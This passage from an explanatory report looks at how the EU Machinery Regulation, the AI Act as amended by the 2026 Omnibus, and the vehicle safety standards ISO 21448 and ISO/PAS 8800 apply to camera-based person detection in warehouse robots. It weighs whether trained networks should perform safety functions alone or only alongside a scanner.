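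The wording favours the narrower reading. Almost any control program responds differently to different inputs, as a thermostat does when a room cools, but that does not make its behaviour "self-evolving". If lawmakers had wanted to include every trained network, they could have written "using machine learning" without "self-evolving". The risk assessment must also include hazards that arise over the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after sale.

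The purpose of the list favours the broader reading. A category that presents a serious risk belongs in Part A if, for example, the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain. They are just as uncertain for a detector that no longer learns but meets a new scene as for one that is still learning. The regulation also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even while learning, where this could create a hazard. Few manufacturers would therefore let a safety function keep learning in the warehouse, so the two categories would cover very few products on the narrow reading.

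The practical effect depends on how the network reaches the market. The table is the author's interpretation of the annex.

| Product | If a frozen network is self-evolving | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Camera unit sold separately to detect people | Part A: a notified body must assess it | Part B: a notified body must assess it unless harmonised standards cover it fully |
| Camera system that the manufacturer builds into its own robot | Part A: a notified body must assess the embedded system | No matching entry, so the manufacturer apparently assesses it alone |

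The dispute may make little difference at first for a separate camera unit. Participants in the Commission's meeting were concerned that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements on AI, so a manufacturer would struggle to find one that covers them all. For a built-in system, the outcome of the dispute could determine whether anyone independent examines the network.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) specify that for machines with embedded self-evolving systems, a notified body's compulsory assessment covers only those systems. The manufacturer remains responsible for the rest of the robot, including its brakes. Whether a late detection injures someone depends on both the assessed systems and the rest of the robot, as the Tempe crash showed.

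Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation with a group of experts from governments, industry and other bodies. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions but did not describe them. The subgroup's leader had written a base proposal for the others to comment on.

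Four chapters of the European Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation had appeared by 11 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. They cover protection against corruption of software and control systems, seat belts and other restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The Commission planned to publish the complete guide before the end of the year.

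The guide will not be binding. At the Commission's April meeting, during a separate discussion of seat belts, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text. A manufacturer who wants to sell the second design in January 2027 would be prudent to involve a notified body, since otherwise it could have robots on the market that never had an assessment that was compulsory.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

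Until July 2026, the manufacturer also had to prepare for the EU's AI Act, which regulates *high-risk* AI systems in many kinds of product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. As a result, most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery.

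The AI Act's requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The additions must also reflect its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

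The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for up to 18 months before these requirements do. In the meantime, the general duties on risk assessment and control systems cover the robot, but they contain nothing as specific as the AI Act's rules on training data. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those cited under the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.

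The dispute about frozen networks also matters for the AI Act. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system in a product of this kind is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. If a built-in frozen network needs no notified body, it may also be exempt from the high-risk requirements due in 2028.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems meant only for convenience, automation or better performance. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, so a manufacturer should not be able to exclude the speed-setting camera in the second design by describing it as a productivity feature. If that camera misses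 someone, the robot endangers them by continuing at 1.5 metres per second. If a scanner could still stop the robot in time, a camera failure would mostly cause delays, and the case for excluding the camera would be much stronger.

The change was contentious. The amendment on machinery came at short notice, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

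Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the main benefit for manufacturers is that, in principle, they no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, supported the move to Section B but objected during the negotiations to the accompanying provisions because it feared that a halfway solution would cause more confusion than the original rules.

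Some groups also want more time under the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions, they jointly propose that the regulation's AI provisions start at least 24 months after the official guide has settled how to interpret them. If the guide is finished in December 2026, the provisions would start in December 2028 at the earliest.

### Evidence borrowed from road vehicles

Neither law describes in detail how to show that a detector works in unseen scenes. Two documents for road vehicles give more detail, and a robot manufacturer can borrow from them.

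ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The overlooked plank and the overlooked person are both examples. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that few enough remain.

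For the warehouse robot, known scenarios might include a worker half hidden by a pallet or obscured by glare from a loading door. The manufacturer could search for unknown scenarios by running robots under supervision in several warehouses and recording every encounter with a person. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. This is roughly the number of kinds recorded exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. With six such kinds in 2,000 encounters, the chance is 0.3 per cent. At ten encounters an hour, the robot would meet a new kind about every 33 hours.

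Most new kinds of encounter may be harmless, and the estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters. It also assumes that the warehouse stays the same, so a new uniform or type of packaging can suddenly make it too low.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, focuses on the AI component. It calls for an argument much like the one AMLAS produces, from safety requirements and datasets to monitoring during use. If the detector misses workers behind plastic film, the manufacturer can use ISO 21448 to assess what the vehicle does next and how risky that is, and ISO/PAS 8800 to examine why the component failed, for example because the training images contained no plastic film. The manufacturer needs both kinds of evidence.

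| Document | Status for the warehouse robot | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Law from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, safety requirements, and a notified body for some products | How often a working detector may miss a person |
| AI Act | Law, but mainly through additions to the Machinery Regulation due by August 2028 | Rules on data, accuracy, oversight and monitoring | The wording of those additions |
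| ISO 3691-4 | Voluntary | Performance level d for detecting people | How often people are outside the scanner's plane |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary, written for road vehicles | A search for hazards without a fault, including unknown scenarios | The acceptable remaining risk, which developers have to set and justify |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, written for road vehicles | Evidence about the AI component and its data | A pass mark for the component |

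None of these documents sets a maximum probability that a working perception component misses a person in an unseen scene. California's November 2026 order barring Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways doesn't set one either. The omission is understandable, because the right limit depends on the robot's speed and weight and on how often it meets people, and no single figure would suit both a pallet carrier and a small cleaning robot. But without a set limit, a manufacturer proposes its own, and a notified body, if there is one, has little to compare it with.

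None of these documents specifies how much a warehouse may change before the safety evidence no longer applies. A type-examination certificate under the Machinery Regulation can be valid for five years, according to the notified bodies' recommendations. In that time, a warehouse may replace its racks, its lighting and most of its staff's clothing.

### Keep learned perception out, or admit it with evidence

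One position is that trained networks should not perform safety functions. The camera may help the robot plan its route, but a simple device, such as a scanner, must be able to stop it. Engineers can state what a scanner detects, test it against objects of known size and reflectivity, and expect the same result next year. They can only sample a network's behaviour, and most companies cannot run 3 million hours of tests. Intertek adds that mature tools and harmonised standards for validating such systems are still missing, and that many safety teams lack experience with data bias and model validation.

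Those who oppose excluding cameras argue that the law requires manufacturers to reduce risks to people. A scanner that works perfectly can still miss an overhanging plank, or a person leaning into the aisle, and the robot may then hit them. Excluding cameras because their errors are hard to measure would leave that risk in place. A camera can also recognise a person well before they reach the protective zone, so the robot can slow down early instead of braking hard.

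How good the camera has to be depends on whether it replaces the scanner or adds to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one encounter in 10,000 the person is in the robot's way but outside the scanner's plane. Adding a camera that detects 90 per cent of these people reduces the misses to one in 100,000 encounters, and a few hundred staged tests are enough to show that it does so. A camera that replaces the scanner has to miss fewer than one person in 10,000 just to match it. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

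Adding the camera is safe only if it can slow or stop the robot but never override the scanner. The manufacturer also must not use the camera to justify shrinking the protective zone or letting the robot drive faster than the zone allows. False alarms would then delay the robot without making it less safe, although workers who lose patience with them may try to switch the camera off.

On this evidence, the first design with an added camera is better for the warehouse than either original design. The argument for keeping networks out is strong against the second design, where nothing else stops the robot if the network misses a person, but weak against a camera that can only make the robot more cautious. It is also weaker outdoors, where rain, slopes and long stopping distances make a flat protective zone much less useful and a manufacturer may have no simple sensor to use instead.

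The law could discourage manufacturers from combining a camera with a scanner. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A camera added to protect people from overhead hazards seems to meet that definition, so its manufacturer may need a notified body. A competitor who sells the robot with only the scanner would not need one for a camera, but would still have to address overhead hazards in its risk assessment, for example by keeping aisles clear or fitting a second scanner at a different height.
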